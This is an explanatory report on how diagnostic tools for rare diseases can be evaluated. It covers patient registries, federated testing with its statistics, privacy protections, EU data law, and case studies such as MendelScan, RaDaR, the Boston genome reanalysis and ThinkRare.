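If a rare disease has 40 known patients, they may be spread across 25 hospitals in a dozen countries, so a developer who wants to test a diagnostic tool on more than a handful has to pool them. One route is a registry, an organised collection of records of patients with a given disease, often drawn from many hospitals. The other is federated evaluation, in which the developer sends the tool to each hospital, and the hospital keeps its records and returns only summary results.

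### What registries hold and who runs them

A registry entry typically gives the patient's diagnosis, the dates of first symptoms and diagnosis, the main signs and the treatment. *Abstracts of the ERICA ERN research conference* (2026) describes the European registries for rare hormone and bone conditions, which have two parts. In a monthly survey, clinics report how many new patients they have seen. In the Core Registry, clinicians fill in standard fields and condition-specific questions, and patients report on their own health.

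Researchers set up most registries to study how diseases progress and to find volunteers for drug trials, so an entry often lacks the photograph, scan or full notes that a diagnostic tool needs as input. Because everyone in a disease registry has the disease, the registry can supply patients for measuring sensitivity but not specificity.

The largest European effort is the European Reference Networks, 24 groups of specialist clinics that the EU launched in 2017, each covering one family of diseases. Graessner, Ripp and colleagues (2026), in *European Reference Networks*, count 1,606 clinics in 375 hospitals, which saw 416,234 new patients in 2024. Each network is building its own registry, and ERN BOND's *European Reference Networks* (2025) reports nearly 110,000 patients recorded in the latest reporting period. The networks vary greatly, as these 2024 figures from the European Commission's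 *European Reference Networks Monitoring report 2025* (2025) show.

| Network | New patients seen | Patients added to the registry | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hormone conditions (Endo-ERN) | 21,052 | 15,983 | 76% |
| Neurological diseases (ERN-RND) | 7,439 | 8,116 | 109% |
| Epilepsies (EpiCARE) | 12,737 | 6,643 | 52% |
| Kidney diseases (ERKNet) | 6,883 | 4,982 | 72% |
| Lung diseases (ERN-LUNG) | 16,554 | 2,091 | 13% |
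| Skin diseases (ERN-SKIN) | 6,780 | 11 | 0.2% |
| Eye diseases (ERN-EYE) | 19,863 | 0 | 0% |

The ratio is the year's uploads divided by the year's new patients, although the Commission calls it the percentage of a network's patients in the registry. It can exceed 100%, presumably when clinics enter patients they first saw in earlier years. The Commission also warns that networks interpreted the indicators differently. Even so, a developer of a tool for rare eye diseases could expect little from that network's registry.

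The European Rare Diseases Research Alliance (ERDERA) started in September 2024 and, according to its *EURORDIS champions patient-centred innovation in rare disease research*, has 178 member organisations in 37 countries. It expects to spend about €380 million by 2031. In its first year, ERDERA assembled 10,000 sets of genetic data and recorded signs from people whom doctors had not been able to diagnose, and it aims for 100,000. Nobody can score a diagnostic tool on these cases yet because the correct diagnoses are unknown, but a developer could store the tool's answers now and score them as researchers solve the cases. This would also rule out contamination, since the diagnoses could not have been in the tool's training data. However, the cases researchers solve first are probably the easier ones.

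In the United States, the nonprofit Critical Path Institute (C-Path) runs the Rare Disease Cures Accelerator-Data and Analytics Platform (RDCA-DAP), which combines data from patient registries, clinical trials and studies of how untreated diseases progress. The FDA and its parent department provide 43% of C-Path's funding (C-Path, 2026). In June 2026 the platform covered more than 49 disease areas and held the largest database for Friedreich's ataxia, an inherited nerve disease, according to C-Path's *Rare/Orphan and Pediatric Disease Programs* (2026). In July C-Path announced a continuous data feed from Matrix, a commercial registry program, starting with three genetic conditions. The platform exists to speed up drug development, so a developer of diagnostic software would have to check disease by disease whether the records contain the inputs the software needs.

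Matchmaker Exchange links databases so that doctors who suspect a gene is causing an undiagnosed patient's disease can find other doctors with similar patients. By January 2023 it connected eight databases with more than 200,000 cases, according to *Targeted Sequencing Approach and Its Clinical Applications for the Molecular Diagnosis*. *Leaving no patient behind!* reports that about half of the genes submitted get a match and about 15% of matches succeed. Most cases in the network are unsolved, so it is a poor test set, but it helps create future test sets because a successful match can supply the second unrelated patient whom Orphanet requires before it lists a disease.

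The GestaltMatcher Database contains the photographs, confirmed diagnoses and phenotype terms that a diagnostic tool needs. Lesmann, Hustinx and colleagues (2024) present it in *GestaltMatcher Database* as a global reference for facial variation in rare diseases. A German nonprofit runs it, and a committee reviews each application for access. The set used in *Two novel cases with PIGQ-CDG* had 7,459 images of 449 disorders, but the images were spread unevenly across disorders. In an experiment on the database in *Accurate and Private Diagnosis of Rare Genetic Syndromes from Facial Images* (Ünal, Baykara and colleagues, 2025), 204 disorders had at least seven images each, and only 11 had more than 100.

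The PIGQ study shows that the database can offer little for the rarest conditions. It tested whether the GestaltMatcher software would find seven photographs of four people with a disorder caused by the gene PIGQ similar to one another among the 7,459 others. The best match among the seven ranked 43rd. However, the software often picked out patients from the wider group of related disorders, which could still help a doctor decide which genes to examine.

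### A common format for cases

Hospitals can pool cases only if they describe them the same way. A phenopacket is a file that describes one patient in a standard layout, with phenotype terms, measurements, gene variants, diagnosis and treatment. The Global Alliance for Genomics and Health, a standards body, released the format in 2022, and it is now an ISO standard.

The format can keep details that a plain list of terms loses. *The Human Phenotype Ontology in 2024* gives the example of a child whose severe daily spasms began in infancy and stopped at the age of four years and two months. The file also records that doctors checked for developmental delay and did not find it. This matters for testing because in most records a missing sign may mean either that the patient did not have it or that nobody looked.

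*A corpus of GA4GH phenopackets* introduced a public collection of 6,668 cases that curators took from 959 publications. The cases cover 475 genetic diseases, with an average of 14 per disease. *Consistent performance of large language models in rare disease diagnosis* used 4,917 of them to test language models in ten languages. Like other published cases, these may already be in a model's training data. The phenopacket format would be more valuable for testing if hospitals used it for patients whose cases have not been published, since every hospital could then run a tool on files with the same structure.

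### Federated evaluation, step by step

A federated test has five steps.

1. The organisers write a case definition, for example "two disease-causing variants in gene X, or one such variant and an abnormal enzyme test". They also fix what the tool will see, such as notes up to the date of the first specialist referral. Each hospital then lists every patient who fits, before anyone has seen a result.
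2. The developer freezes the model and packages it with the scoring program. Each hospital checks that it has received the same version.
3. Each hospital runs the package on its own computers and counts its patients and the correct answers. It can do the same with people who don't have the disease, to measure specificity.
4. Each hospital returns the counts and nothing else.
5. The organisers combine the counts.

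Developers never see the patient records, so they cannot adjust the model to fit the test patients, but they also cannot examine its errors. If the tool fails at one hospital because its scanner saves images in an unusual format, someone there has to notice.

### Eight hospitals, thirty patients

Suppose eight hospitals have 30 patients between them. The table gives two possible sets of results, both with 24 correct answers.

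| Hospital | Patients | Correct, if hospitals are alike | Correct, if hospitals differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| B | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| C | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| E | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| F | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| G | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| H | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 30 | 24 | 24 |

Adding up the counts gives a sensitivity of 80% in both cases, with an exact 95% interval of 61% to 92%. That interval assumes that the tool has the same true sensitivity everywhere. A random-effects model drops this assumption. It is a hierarchical model, like the one used for partial pooling, but with hospitals in place of diseases and τ for the standard deviation of their true sensitivities. In a simple version, hospital i with nᵢ patients gets this weight:

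wᵢ = 1 / (τ² + s²/nᵢ)

Here s² is the variance of individual results within hospitals. The pooled sensitivity is the weighted average of the hospitals' scores, and its standard error is 1/√(Σwᵢ).

When the hospitals are alike, their scores differ no more than chance would produce, so the estimate of τ is zero. The weights are then proportional to the number of patients, and the result is again 80%.

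When the hospitals differ, the estimate of τ is 35 percentage points and s² is about 0.06. The weights become nearly equal, with hospital H getting 10% of the weight for 3% of the patients and hospital A getting 14% for 20% of the patients. The pooled sensitivity falls to 66%, with a 95% interval of about 35% to 97%. The tool's sensitivity was 80% on these 30 patients, and 66% is the estimate for an average hospital. At a ninth hospital, almost any sensitivity would be plausible. A useful next step is to find out what hospitals F, G and H have in common, such as a different microscope or milder patients.

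These figures are approximate, because the formula relies on a bell curve and there are only eight hospitals. The standard meta-analysis method would convert each score to log-odds, but six of the eight hospitals scored 0% or 100%, where log-odds are infinite. Analysts with data like these should fit a logistic random-effects model to the counts.

An estimate of zero for τ is also weak evidence that hospitals are alike, since groups this small can easily hide real differences. Suppose the true sensitivity varied between hospitals with a standard deviation of 15 points. The 30 patients would then carry as much information as 20 independent ones:

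effective patients = N / (1 + (Σnᵢ²/N − 1) × τ² / (p(1 − p))) = 30 / (1 + 3.53 × 0.14) ≈ 20

The exact interval for 16 of 20, 56% to 94%, summarizes the first set of results more fairly than 61% to 92%. Differences of this size are realistic, since RaDaR's scores varied about this much across its four test hospitals.

### Federated training and federated testing

Most federated studies of rare diseases concern training. In federated training, each hospital adjusts a copy of the model on its own patients and sends the changes to a central server, which averages them, and the cycle repeats many times. This can produce a better model, but the developer still needs test patients to find out how good it is.

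In the best-known example, *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection* (2022), Pati, Baid and colleagues trained a model to outline glioblastoma, a rare brain cancer, on the scans of 6,314 patients at 71 sites on six continents. It was 33% better than a model trained on public data at outlining the part of the tumour that surgeons can target. Each site held back a fifth of its patients and scored the model on them locally, so the study also included a federated test. But its results may not carry over to a disease with only 40 available patients.

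MedPerf, an open platform from the industry consortium MLCommons, is for testing only. A hospital downloads a packaged model, runs it on its own data, reviews the scores and decides whether to release them. *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* (Zenk, Baid and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition in which 32 institutions tested brain tumour models in this way. The models did well on average but failed badly on some institutions' data. Averaging results over one combined test set might have hidden those failures.

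Work on rarer diseases is at an earlier stage. In *Training Together, Diagnosing Better*, Brull, Aguti and colleagues (2025) trained a model on microscope images from 90 patients with collagen VI-related dystrophies, a group of inherited muscle diseases. The patients came from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and University College London. The model classified each image as healthy or as showing one of three types of mutation. Its F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, was 0.82, compared with 0.75 for a model trained only at the NIH and 0.58 for one trained only in London.

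The test set had 24 images, four of them from London, and the researchers chose ten of the 24 by expert judgement. On average, the federated model got roughly 20 images right and the NIH model about 18, a difference that could easily be luck. The paper's margins of error come from repeating the training ten times, so they don't show how much the result would change with other patients. Five of the 12 authors work for Sherpa.ai, the company whose platform the study used.

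The same paper has a more convincing result about testing. An earlier model for telling patients from healthy people had an F1 score of 0.95 at the institution that built it, but 0.69 when Brull and colleagues ran it on the NIH images. A federated test at even two or three hospitals would have shown this drop before anyone relied on the 0.95.

Ünal and colleagues trained GestaltMatcher in a federated way across simulated hospitals, which they made by dividing the central database into 4, 8 or 16 parts. The federated version kept at least 90% of the accuracy of the ordinary one, even when no two simulated hospitals had a disorder in common. With eight parts, it ranked the right disorder first for about 50% of test images when the disorder had at least seven images. For disorders with fewer images, the figure was 24% when the software had to choose among all the disorders. The ordinary version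 also did poorly on disorders with few images. Splitting one database imitates differences in which diseases hospitals see, but not the differences in how they take photographs or confirm diagnoses that caused trouble in the muscle study.

*Adaptive Federated Few-Shot Rare-Disease Diagnosis with Energy-Aware Secure Aggregation* (2025) proposes a training method for hospitals with very few cases each, on the grounds that standard federated training performs worse there. Graessner and colleagues describe federated learning as still emerging in the European networks. Some networks are developing ways to query each other's registries without moving the data, but not yet systematically.

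### Obstacles and attempted fixes

Pooled data may count the same patient more than once, because one person may see doctors at several hospitals and also join a patient group's registry. Official counts don't rule out duplicates, because ERKNet's *Continuous ERN Monitoring* tells hospitals that belong to several networks to file a separate dossier for each network. Duplicates make a sample look larger than it is. They do more harm if a patient in the test set also appears, under another number, in the training data.

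The usual way to avoid counting a patient twice across registries is to use a code calculated from details that don't change, such as name at birth and date and place of birth. Two registries then produce the same code for the same person without exchanging those details. *Leigh syndrome global patient registry* describes plans for such a code for a rare metabolic disease, and notes that it works only if every database defines it the same way. The code would not identify patients who are related, such as sisters.

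Few ordinary hospital codes correspond to a single rare disease, so a federated test depends on hospitals using Orphanet's ORPHAcodes. In the Commission's report, 26 of Finland's 32 clinics said they used them, as did 125 of Germany's 197 and 4 of Sweden's 45. RDCA-DAP translates inconsistent disease names into Mondo, a shared disease vocabulary, as *Epilepsy disease classification* explains.

Translation does not help if hospitals confirmed the diagnosis differently. If one hospital requires a gene test and another accepts a typical set of symptoms, some of the second hospital's patients may have something else. If one in ten people counted as patients did not have the disease, a perfect tool would score about 90%. A strict case definition avoids this but leaves fewer patients, so the organisers could count patients with and without genetic proof separately.

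**Small counts can identify people.** Hospital H has one patient. If it reports "0 of 1", anyone who knows that patient learns that the tool missed the diagnosis, and a breakdown by age and sex could reveal more. Data holders therefore often refuse to release counts below a minimum such as five. With a minimum of five, only hospitals A, B and C in the example could report, leaving 17 of the 30 patients. If the hospitals differed as in the last column, the tool would score 17 of 17.

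Hospitals can instead hide their counts with random numbers that cancel out. Hospital A adds 412 to its count, hospital B subtracts 412, and so on, so only the total is meaningful. Ünal and colleagues used such masks to protect the models that hospitals exchanged during training. In testing, however, a total of 24 of 30 doesn't show whether the hospitals' results differ.

Another masked sum solves most of this. Each hospital also sends x²/n, where x is its number of correct answers and n its number of patients. With 24 correct answers out of 30 in total, the sum would be 19.2 if every hospital had the same score. It is 19.5 in the first set of results and 22.7 in the second, so the organisers can see that the hospitals differ without learning which ones did badly. They can estimate τ from these sums and collect the weighted scores in a second masked round.

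Differential privacy, which adds random noise to each count, is less suitable. At a common setting, the noise at each hospital has a standard deviation of 1.4 patients. Across eight hospitals, the noise in the total has a standard deviation of about four patients, or 13 percentage points.

Registries draw mainly on expert clinics, which tend to see the more severe patients. Suppose 80% of a registry's patients are severe, and a tool recognises 90% of severe cases and 50% of mild ones. Its measured sensitivity will be 82%, but if only half of all patients are severe, its true sensitivity is 70%. An analyst can reweight the results to match the true mix of patients, but for many diseases nobody knows that mix, and a registry of 30 patients would include only six mild cases, too few for a reliable estimate. A monthly survey like the one for hormone and bone conditions helps a little, because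 it shows how many patients the clinics saw but did not enter in the full registry.

Patients who agreed to research on their disease may not have agreed to a company testing its product. According to Ünal and colleagues, EU data protection law allows transfers of patient data only with the patient's explicit consent or for a compelling medical need. The law also has provisions for scientific research, but countries apply them differently. A federated test avoids the transfer, but running a model on someone's records still uses their data and needs a legal basis. ERDERA has made its partners jointly responsible for its shared datasets and gives outside researchers access only after approving their proposals.

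### The European Health Data Space

The European Health Data Space Regulation, a new EU law, should make health data easier to access. It took effect on 26 March 2025 (TransplantChild, 2026), but its rules on reusing data for research will not apply until March 2029 for most types, including hospital records and disease registries, and March 2031 for genetic data.

From those dates, a developer will be able to apply to a national health data access body for a permit, and hospitals and registries will have to supply the data the permit covers. The permitted purposes explicitly include testing and evaluating algorithms, such as AI systems and medical devices. The developer will work inside a secure computing environment and take out only anonymous results. A national body could therefore authorise a test on data from a country's patients, and the developer would not have to negotiate with each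 hospital.

The law does not remove the statistical problems. A count of one patient is hard to make anonymous, so the limits on small numbers will remain. Patients will have a right to opt out, and for a disease with 30 patients in Europe, three refusals would remove a tenth of the test set. The law also cannot make records comparable if hospitals have described the same disease in different ways. Until 2031, developers of genetic disease tools that need a patient's sequence will depend on existing registries and on hospitals that volunteer.

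## Searches of health records and confirmed diagnoses

Hospitals and general practices hold the records of many people with rare diseases, some of them undiagnosed. A developer can run a tool over these records and check its suggestions, either against diagnoses that doctors had recorded or by testing the people the tool picked out. An advantage of testing is that the hospital did not know the answer when the tool gave it.

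### Looking up diagnoses in general-practice records

MendelScan, a product of the British company Mendelian, searches the coded entries in family doctors' records for people who might have a rare disease, so that a doctor can review them. *Evaluating algorithmic approaches to rare disease case-finding* (Boardman-Pretty, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), written by company staff and outside collaborators, reports tests of 42 MendelScan algorithms covering 34 diseases. Some of the algorithms are simple rules and others add up weighted points. The developers based them on published diagnostic criteria and expert advice. The one for DiGeorge syndrome looks for features such as heart conditions, palate abnormalities and immune deficiency.

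The data came from a research database of 24 million patients at more than 1,100 UK practices. The researchers took all 39,655 people with a diagnostic code for one of the 34 diseases, plus two million people chosen at random as controls. A flag counted as correct if the person had the code for that algorithm's disease, and as wrong if the person was a control without it. The table gives the median across the 42 algorithms.

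| Measure | Median | What it means in a general practice |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 3.8% | Of 26 patients with the disease, the algorithm flags one |
| Specificity | 99.9966% | It wrongly flags one person in about 29,000 |
| Flag rate | 3.7 per 100,000 | A practice with 10,000 patients gets a flag from about one algorithm in three |
| Positive predictive value | 3.1% | Of 32 flagged people, one has the disease |
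| Likelihood ratio of a flag | 1,167 | A flag multiplies the odds of having the disease by 1,167 |
| Likelihood ratio of no flag | 0.96 | The absence of a flag lowers the odds by 4% |

A likelihood ratio is how often a result occurs in people with a disease divided by how often it occurs in people without it. For a flag, that is the sensitivity divided by the false-alarm rate. If a disease affects 1 person in 50,000, a flag from the median algorithm raises a patient's chance of having it to about 1 in 44, which may justify half an hour of a doctor's time. Without a flag, the chance falls only to 1 in 52,000, so a doctor should not treat the absence of a flag as reassurance.

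The workload looks manageable. If a practice with 10,000 patients ran one typical algorithm for each of the 34 diseases, it would have about 13 records to review. At a positive predictive value of 3.1%, two or three such practices would find one patient between them. These estimates are rough because they combine medians from different algorithms. Boardman-Pretty and colleagues point out that the NHS urgently refers people for suspected cancer when their symptoms carry a 3% chance of it.

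Mendelian accepted the low sensitivity to keep the number of flags down. One version of the algorithm for alpha-1 antitrypsin deficiency, an inherited condition, had a specificity of 99.32% but still flagged 679 people per 100,000, or 68 in a practice of 10,000, for this disease alone. Records also limit what any algorithm can find. The algorithm for childhood hypophosphatasia, a bone disease, relies on blood tests that family doctors seldom order for children, and its sensitivity was low.

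The positive predictive values are less certain than the specificities because nobody knows exactly how common each disease is. For Williams syndrome, a genetic disorder that affects the heart and development, the value was 42% using the prevalence in published studies and 11% using that of the diagnosis code in the database. This implies that the published prevalence is about six times the coded prevalence. Some patients are undiagnosed, and others have a diagnosis that nobody coded, but the published figure may also be too high.

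Both values count everyone with the disease, including people whose doctors already know about it. Suppose 42 of 100 flagged people have Williams syndrome and 30 of those 42 are already diagnosed. Without those 30, 12 of the remaining 70 flags, or 17%, would lead to a new diagnosis. The values could also be too low, because the study counted every flagged control as a false alarm. The median algorithm flagged about 68 of the two million controls, and some of them may have been undiagnosed patients, whom MendelScan is designed to find.

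### Diseases with few cases

With two million controls, specificity can be estimated precisely. If an algorithm flags 68 of them, the 95% interval for its false-alarm rate is about 2.6 to 4.3 per 100,000. The sensitivity estimates are based on far fewer people, and the database held only one patient with Good syndrome, a rare immune deficiency. The measured sensitivity of the algorithm for that disease could therefore be only 0%, with an exact 95% interval of 0% to 97.5%, or 100%, with an interval of 2.5% to 100%.

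In Gaucher disease, in which fatty substances build up in the organs, the algorithm flagged some patients a median of 170 months (about 14 years) before their diagnosis. That median is based on only three patients, or 43% of the seven the algorithm flagged, and the exact confidence interval for that percentage is 10% to 82%. The median also excludes patients flagged only after diagnosis, so it could not have been zero or negative.

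The main problem in testing the algorithm for fibrodysplasia ossificans progressiva, in which muscle gradually turns to bone, was that the diagnostic code also covers other conditions. The algorithm flagged none of the 229 people with the code, but published prevalence suggests that fewer than 20 of them had the disease. If all 229 had it, the rule of three would put the sensitivity below about 1.3%. With 20 true cases the upper limit would be 14%, and with fewer it would be higher. The test therefore could not show whether the algorithm can detect the disease. Boardman-Pretty and colleagues still see a case for using the algorithm, because early diagnosis matters greatly in this disease and the physical signs are well established.

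The evidence was better for common variable immunodeficiency (CVID), in which the body makes too few antibodies. The algorithm's sensitivity was 9.7%. About 82% of the patients it flagged were flagged before their diagnosis, and 39% at least a year before. Out of 1,000 patients with CVID, it would flag 97, including 79 before diagnosis and 38 at least a year before. For Turner syndrome, most flags came after diagnosis, probably because doctors often record a patient's signs only once they know the cause. Including these late flags in the sensitivity overstates how many undiagnosed people the tool would find.

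Mendelian had already tried an earlier version of MendelScan in practice. In *Is it possible to implement a rare disease case-finding tool*, Buendia, Shankar and colleagues (2022) ran it on the records of 68,705 patients in one part of the UK, and a doctor reviewed every flagged record. Family doctors considered a rare disease a reasonable possibility in nine patients, and all nine had further evaluation. A pilot like this can show that practices are able to handle the flags, but nine patients are too few to measure accuracy.

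### Replaying patients' visits

A diagnostic tool is of little use if it helps only after doctors have found the diagnosis, so in the RaDaR study Chen and colleagues tested how early their language model would have named the right disease. They collected the records of 113 patients from two of their four test hospitals, Peking Union and Xuanwu. All had a confirmed rare disease that nobody had diagnosed or clearly suspected at their first visit there.

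The researchers replayed each patient's history one visit at a time. RaDaR received the notes from the first visit and listed up to ten diseases, then received the notes from the first two visits and made a new list, and so on. The replay stopped at the visit where doctors first recorded a suspicion of the final diagnosis or ordered a test specific to it, and the researchers cut that visit's notes just before that point. Reviewers then found the earliest list that contained the right disease or strongly implied it.

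RaDaR named the disease at an earlier visit than the doctors in 69 patients (61%), at the same visit in 29 (26%) and not at all in 15 (13%). The average lead was 1.6 visits, or 1.9 months, with a 95% interval of 0.6 to 3.2 months. A few patients account for much of it, since the lead was more than three months for only 13 of the 113. The paper's results section implies that the 61% counts diseases named anywhere in RaDaR's list of ten, but its methods section describes the main results as covering the top five.

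One patient had a 16-year history of fatty overgrowth on the left side of the body, and earlier genetic tests on blood had found nothing. RaDaR suggested a disorder of the gene PIK3CA at the first visit. The doctors considered it at the fourth visit, and a tissue biopsy supported it several months after RaDaR's suggestion. The mutation behind this disorder is often absent from blood, so the suggestion could have led doctors to test tissue much sooner.

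The average patient waited 46 months from first symptoms to suspicion, 40 of them before reaching either hospital. The replay covered only the remaining six months, and the average lead of 1.9 months is about 4% of the whole wait. The team also reports a lead of 50% of the time spent at the hospital. That figure is the average of each patient's percentage, so a wait of two weeks counts as much as a wait of two years. Dividing the average lead by the average time at the hospital gives 32%. The team expects RaDaR would save more time if doctors used it earlier, at local hospitals. This is plausible, but the notes there would probably contain less information.

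These figures measure potential lead time, because no doctor saw the lists. For a patient to benefit, a doctor would have had to read up to ten suggestions, pick out the right one, order a test and wait for the result. The average patient had four or five visits before doctors suspected the disease, so RaDaR could have suggested more than 40 diseases by then. The team did not count the wrong suggestions or estimate how many needless tests they would have caused. Everyone in the replay had a rare disease, so it also could not measure how often RaDaR would suggest one to a patient with an ordinary illness.

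The doctors' own work also contributed to RaDaR's success. The model was more likely to switch from a wrong list to a right one when a visit added new scans or procedures, with the odds rising 15% for each new item. Doctors had chosen those investigations, perhaps with the right disease already in mind but not yet in the notes. If so, they suspected the disease before the recorded date, and the replay made RaDaR's lead look longer than it was. The team ran a separate trial with physicians to study whether doctors make better diagnoses when they can see RaDaR's suggestions.

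### Unsolved cases in Boston

Replays and code searches both depend on diagnoses that doctors have already made. Researchers at Boston Children's Hospital, Harvard and OpenAI instead looked for new diagnoses among patients whose genetic tests had given no answer. In *LLM-Assisted Reanalysis of Unsolved Rare Disease Genomes Increases Diagnostic Yield* (Jaech et al., 2026), they gave OpenAI's o3 Deep Research model each patient's phenotype terms, a filtered table of gene variants and, for some patients, doctors' notes. Most cases also included the parents' genetic data. The model had to propose the most plausible genetic cause and explain its evidence.

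OpenAI's *Using AI to help physicians diagnose rare genetic diseases affecting children* (2026) reports that the team first tried the method on solved cases, running each one twice. The model found the right gene and variant both times in 48 of 51 cases with various conditions, and the right diagnosis both times in 45 of 57 neuromuscular cases. In 15 patients whose genomes had been read in longer stretches of DNA, it named the right gene every time and both disease-causing variants in 12.

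The team used solved cases as a validation set to improve the model's instructions, so these scores probably overstate its accuracy on new cases. In OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2026), the study's co-author Suyash Shringarpure describes looking for patterns in the model's mistakes and warning it about them until it was right in 80% to 90% of cases. The reference standard also contained an error. In an early batch of 20 solved cases, the model appeared to get one wrong, but when the researchers checked, they found that the patient had two genetic conditions and they had previously noticed only one.

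The model also rated its own confidence. In the solved cases, its average score was 85.6 when it was consistently right and 42.1 when it was wrong or gave no answer. The researchers used the scores to decide which suggestions deserved attention but did not treat them as probabilities.

The team then ran the method on 376 unsolved cases. Several laboratories and specialist panels had already examined many of them. At least two researchers reviewed each candidate. The team counted a diagnosis only if the variant met the standard criteria for "pathogenic" or "likely pathogenic", a certified clinical laboratory confirmed it, and the clinical team told the family. Eighteen cases met all three requirements.

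| Group | Cases | Diagnoses | Yield | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurodevelopmental conditions | 100 | 10 | 10.0% | 4.9% to 17.6% |
| Neuromuscular disease | 61 | 4 | 6.6% | 1.8% to 16.0% |
| Sudden unexpected death in childhood | 200 | 2 | 1.0% | 0.1% to 3.6% |
| Early psychosis | 15 | 2 | 13.3% | 1.7% to 40.5% |
| All | 376 | 18 | 4.8% | 2.9% to 7.5% |

The yields differ partly because the groups differ. A child's sudden death often has no single-gene explanation, so even a perfect tool would find few diagnoses among those 200 cases. The 13.3% yield for early psychosis is based on only two diagnosed patients, so the true yield could be about the same as in almost any of the other groups.

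Seven of the 18 were rediscoveries, which someone outside the research team had already diagnosed but which were missing from the team's records. The other 11 were new diagnoses, or 2.9% of the cases, with an exact interval of about 1.5% to 5.2%. The rediscoveries are still useful as tests of the model, because an independent laboratory had already established the answer and neither the model nor the reviewers had it. If the team traced the outside records of all 376 patients, it could also count the diagnoses made elsewhere that the model had missed, which would give a rough estimate of sensitivity.

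The model's part in the other 11 is harder to judge because the study had no comparison group. Some of the 18 variants were already listed in public databases as disease-causing. Catherine Brownstein, one of the researchers, said at the OpenAI event that some answers were obvious once the gene had been linked to the disease, but that the link was not known when the team first studied the case. A geneticist or an ordinary program checking the old cases against current databases might have found several of these answers. OpenAI notes that other studies of heavily reviewed cases report single-digit gains.

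At least one diagnosis was less routine. The variant table for a child with early psychosis contained a run of poor-quality readings on chromosome 22 but listed no large deletion. The model connected these readings with the child's heart, immune and psychiatric problems and suggested DiGeorge syndrome, in which part of that chromosome is missing. Genome sequencing confirmed the diagnosis.

The researchers did not measure how much work the false positives created, or how much time and money the method saved. Alan Beggs, who directs the hospital's Manton Center for Orphan Disease Research, said that the model usually proposes between two and six variants per case and that all of them may be wrong. At that rate, 376 cases would produce roughly 750 to 2,260 candidates, or between 42 and 125 for each confirmed diagnosis. The actual workload may have been smaller, since reviewers could start with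 the candidates in which the model was most confident. But knowing the model's confidence could also have influenced how they judged the evidence.

Publicity about the study sometimes left out the number of cases examined. ABC News' *AI model helps some patients get diagnoses after years of uncertainty* (2026) reported that the researchers had reviewed the genetic data of 18 patients, which makes it look as if the model solved every case. Three weeks before the study came out, OpenAI's *Boston Children’s uses AI to unlock new diagnoses* advertised more than 40 diagnoses of previously unresolved conditions. Some of these may come from work outside the study, but readers cannot calculate a yield without knowing how many cases were examined.

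### Flags that lead to a genetic test

ThinkRare, developed at the Children's Hospital of Eastern Ontario (CHEO) in Ottawa, looks for children who, unlike the Boston patients, have not yet had their genes sequenced. It scans the hospital's records for patterns that experts have defined, such as visits to many different clinics. It then alerts the care team that a child may need a genetic test, but does not suggest which disease the child has.

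The CHEO Research Institute (2026) reported that by February 2026 doctors had referred 41 flagged children for testing, and that 70% of those with results had a rare disease. In August, *How AI Is Speeding Up the Diagnostic Odyssey for Rare Diseases* (Spichak, 2026) reported 21 diagnoses and the same 70% rate. These figures imply that about 30 children had results, which gives an exact 95% confidence interval of 51% to 85% for the rate.

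ThinkRare's 70% is very high for a search of hospital records, but it can't be compared with MendelScan's median of 3.1%. The MendelScan figure covers everyone the algorithm flagged, while the ThinkRare figure covers only the flagged children whom doctors chose to refer. If clinicians first set aside children who had an obvious explanation for their symptoms, the 70% measures ThinkRare and the clinicians together. ThinkRare also succeeds if a child has any rare genetic disease, while each MendelScan algorithm has to identify one specific disease.

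This broader target suits the rarest conditions. In September 2024, ThinkRare flagged a toddler with feeding, breathing and heart problems who had been to nine clinics. Five months later, tests showed that he had Char syndrome, which doctors have reported in only a handful of patients worldwide, according to CHEO's *World-first ThinkRare algorithm helps family get early diagnosis of rare genetic disorder*. No developer could assemble a test set for Char syndrome, but his diagnosis is as trustworthy as that of a common genetic disease because it rests on a genetic test.

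Another flagged child was diagnosed with Chung-Jansen syndrome at age ten, and testing then found it in his mother and brothers. One child or family is too few to estimate how many others with the same syndrome ThinkRare would miss. McMaster Children's Hospital, also in Ontario, is finishing an external validation.

PheNet is an algorithm that learned the typical record of a patient with CVID from confirmed cases. PracticeUpdate's *Algorithm From EHR Can ID Common Variable Immunodeficiency Disease* reports that researchers read the charts of the 100 people it ranked highest and judged that 74% very probably had the disease. The reference standard was the researchers' judgement, based on records that the algorithm had also used, so the two could share the same mistakes.

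The team has since started to examine patients in person. After PheNet searched the University of California's medical records, an immunologist reviewed the 500 highest-ranked patients, and each hospital centre found about 15 with a suspected inherited immune disorder. Twenty-five people agreed to genetic sequencing and full immune tests, and about 20 had a disorder that specialists had missed. About 15 suspected patients per centre is a much smaller share than the 74% from the chart review, but the reviewers were looking for people to recruit, and the list may have included patients who already had a diagnosis.

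Even a study with many confirmed patients can have few who are suitable for testing. Chin, Mester and colleagues tested a related method, which counts separate bouts of sinus infection, in *Temporal windowing of recurrent sinusitis improves EHR-based immunodeficiency classification*. They began with 558 people with confirmed CVID, of whom 79 had enough treated infections on record and only five had enough before their diagnosis. Using only the records from before diagnosis, one version of the method flagged four of the five, and another flagged three. The exact 95% confidence interval for four out of five is 28% to 99.5%, and the researchers call the result exploratory.

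### Who gets tested

A laboratory result can make a single finding convincing, but it cannot show how many patients a tool has missed, because hospitals seldom test people the tool did not flag. Sensitivity calculated only from people who were tested will usually be too high if the tool's flags influenced who was tested. Statisticians call this verification bias.

Suppose a hospital treats 100,000 children, of whom 300 have an undiagnosed genetic disease. A tool flags 40 children, the hospital tests them all, and 28 have a genetic disease. Doctors also test 100 unflagged children for other reasons and find a genetic disease in 12 of them.

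| | Children | Tested | Disease found | Disease actually present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 40 | 28 | 28 |
| Not flagged | 99,960 | 100 | 12 | 272 |
| All | 100,000 | 140 | 40 | 300 |

The tool flagged 28 of the 40 children with a confirmed diagnosis, so its sensitivity appears to be 70%. Its true sensitivity is 9%, because it flagged only 28 of the 300 children who have a disease. The 28 diagnoses are correct. The share of flagged children who have a disease is also 70%, and this figure is accurate because the hospital tested every flagged child.

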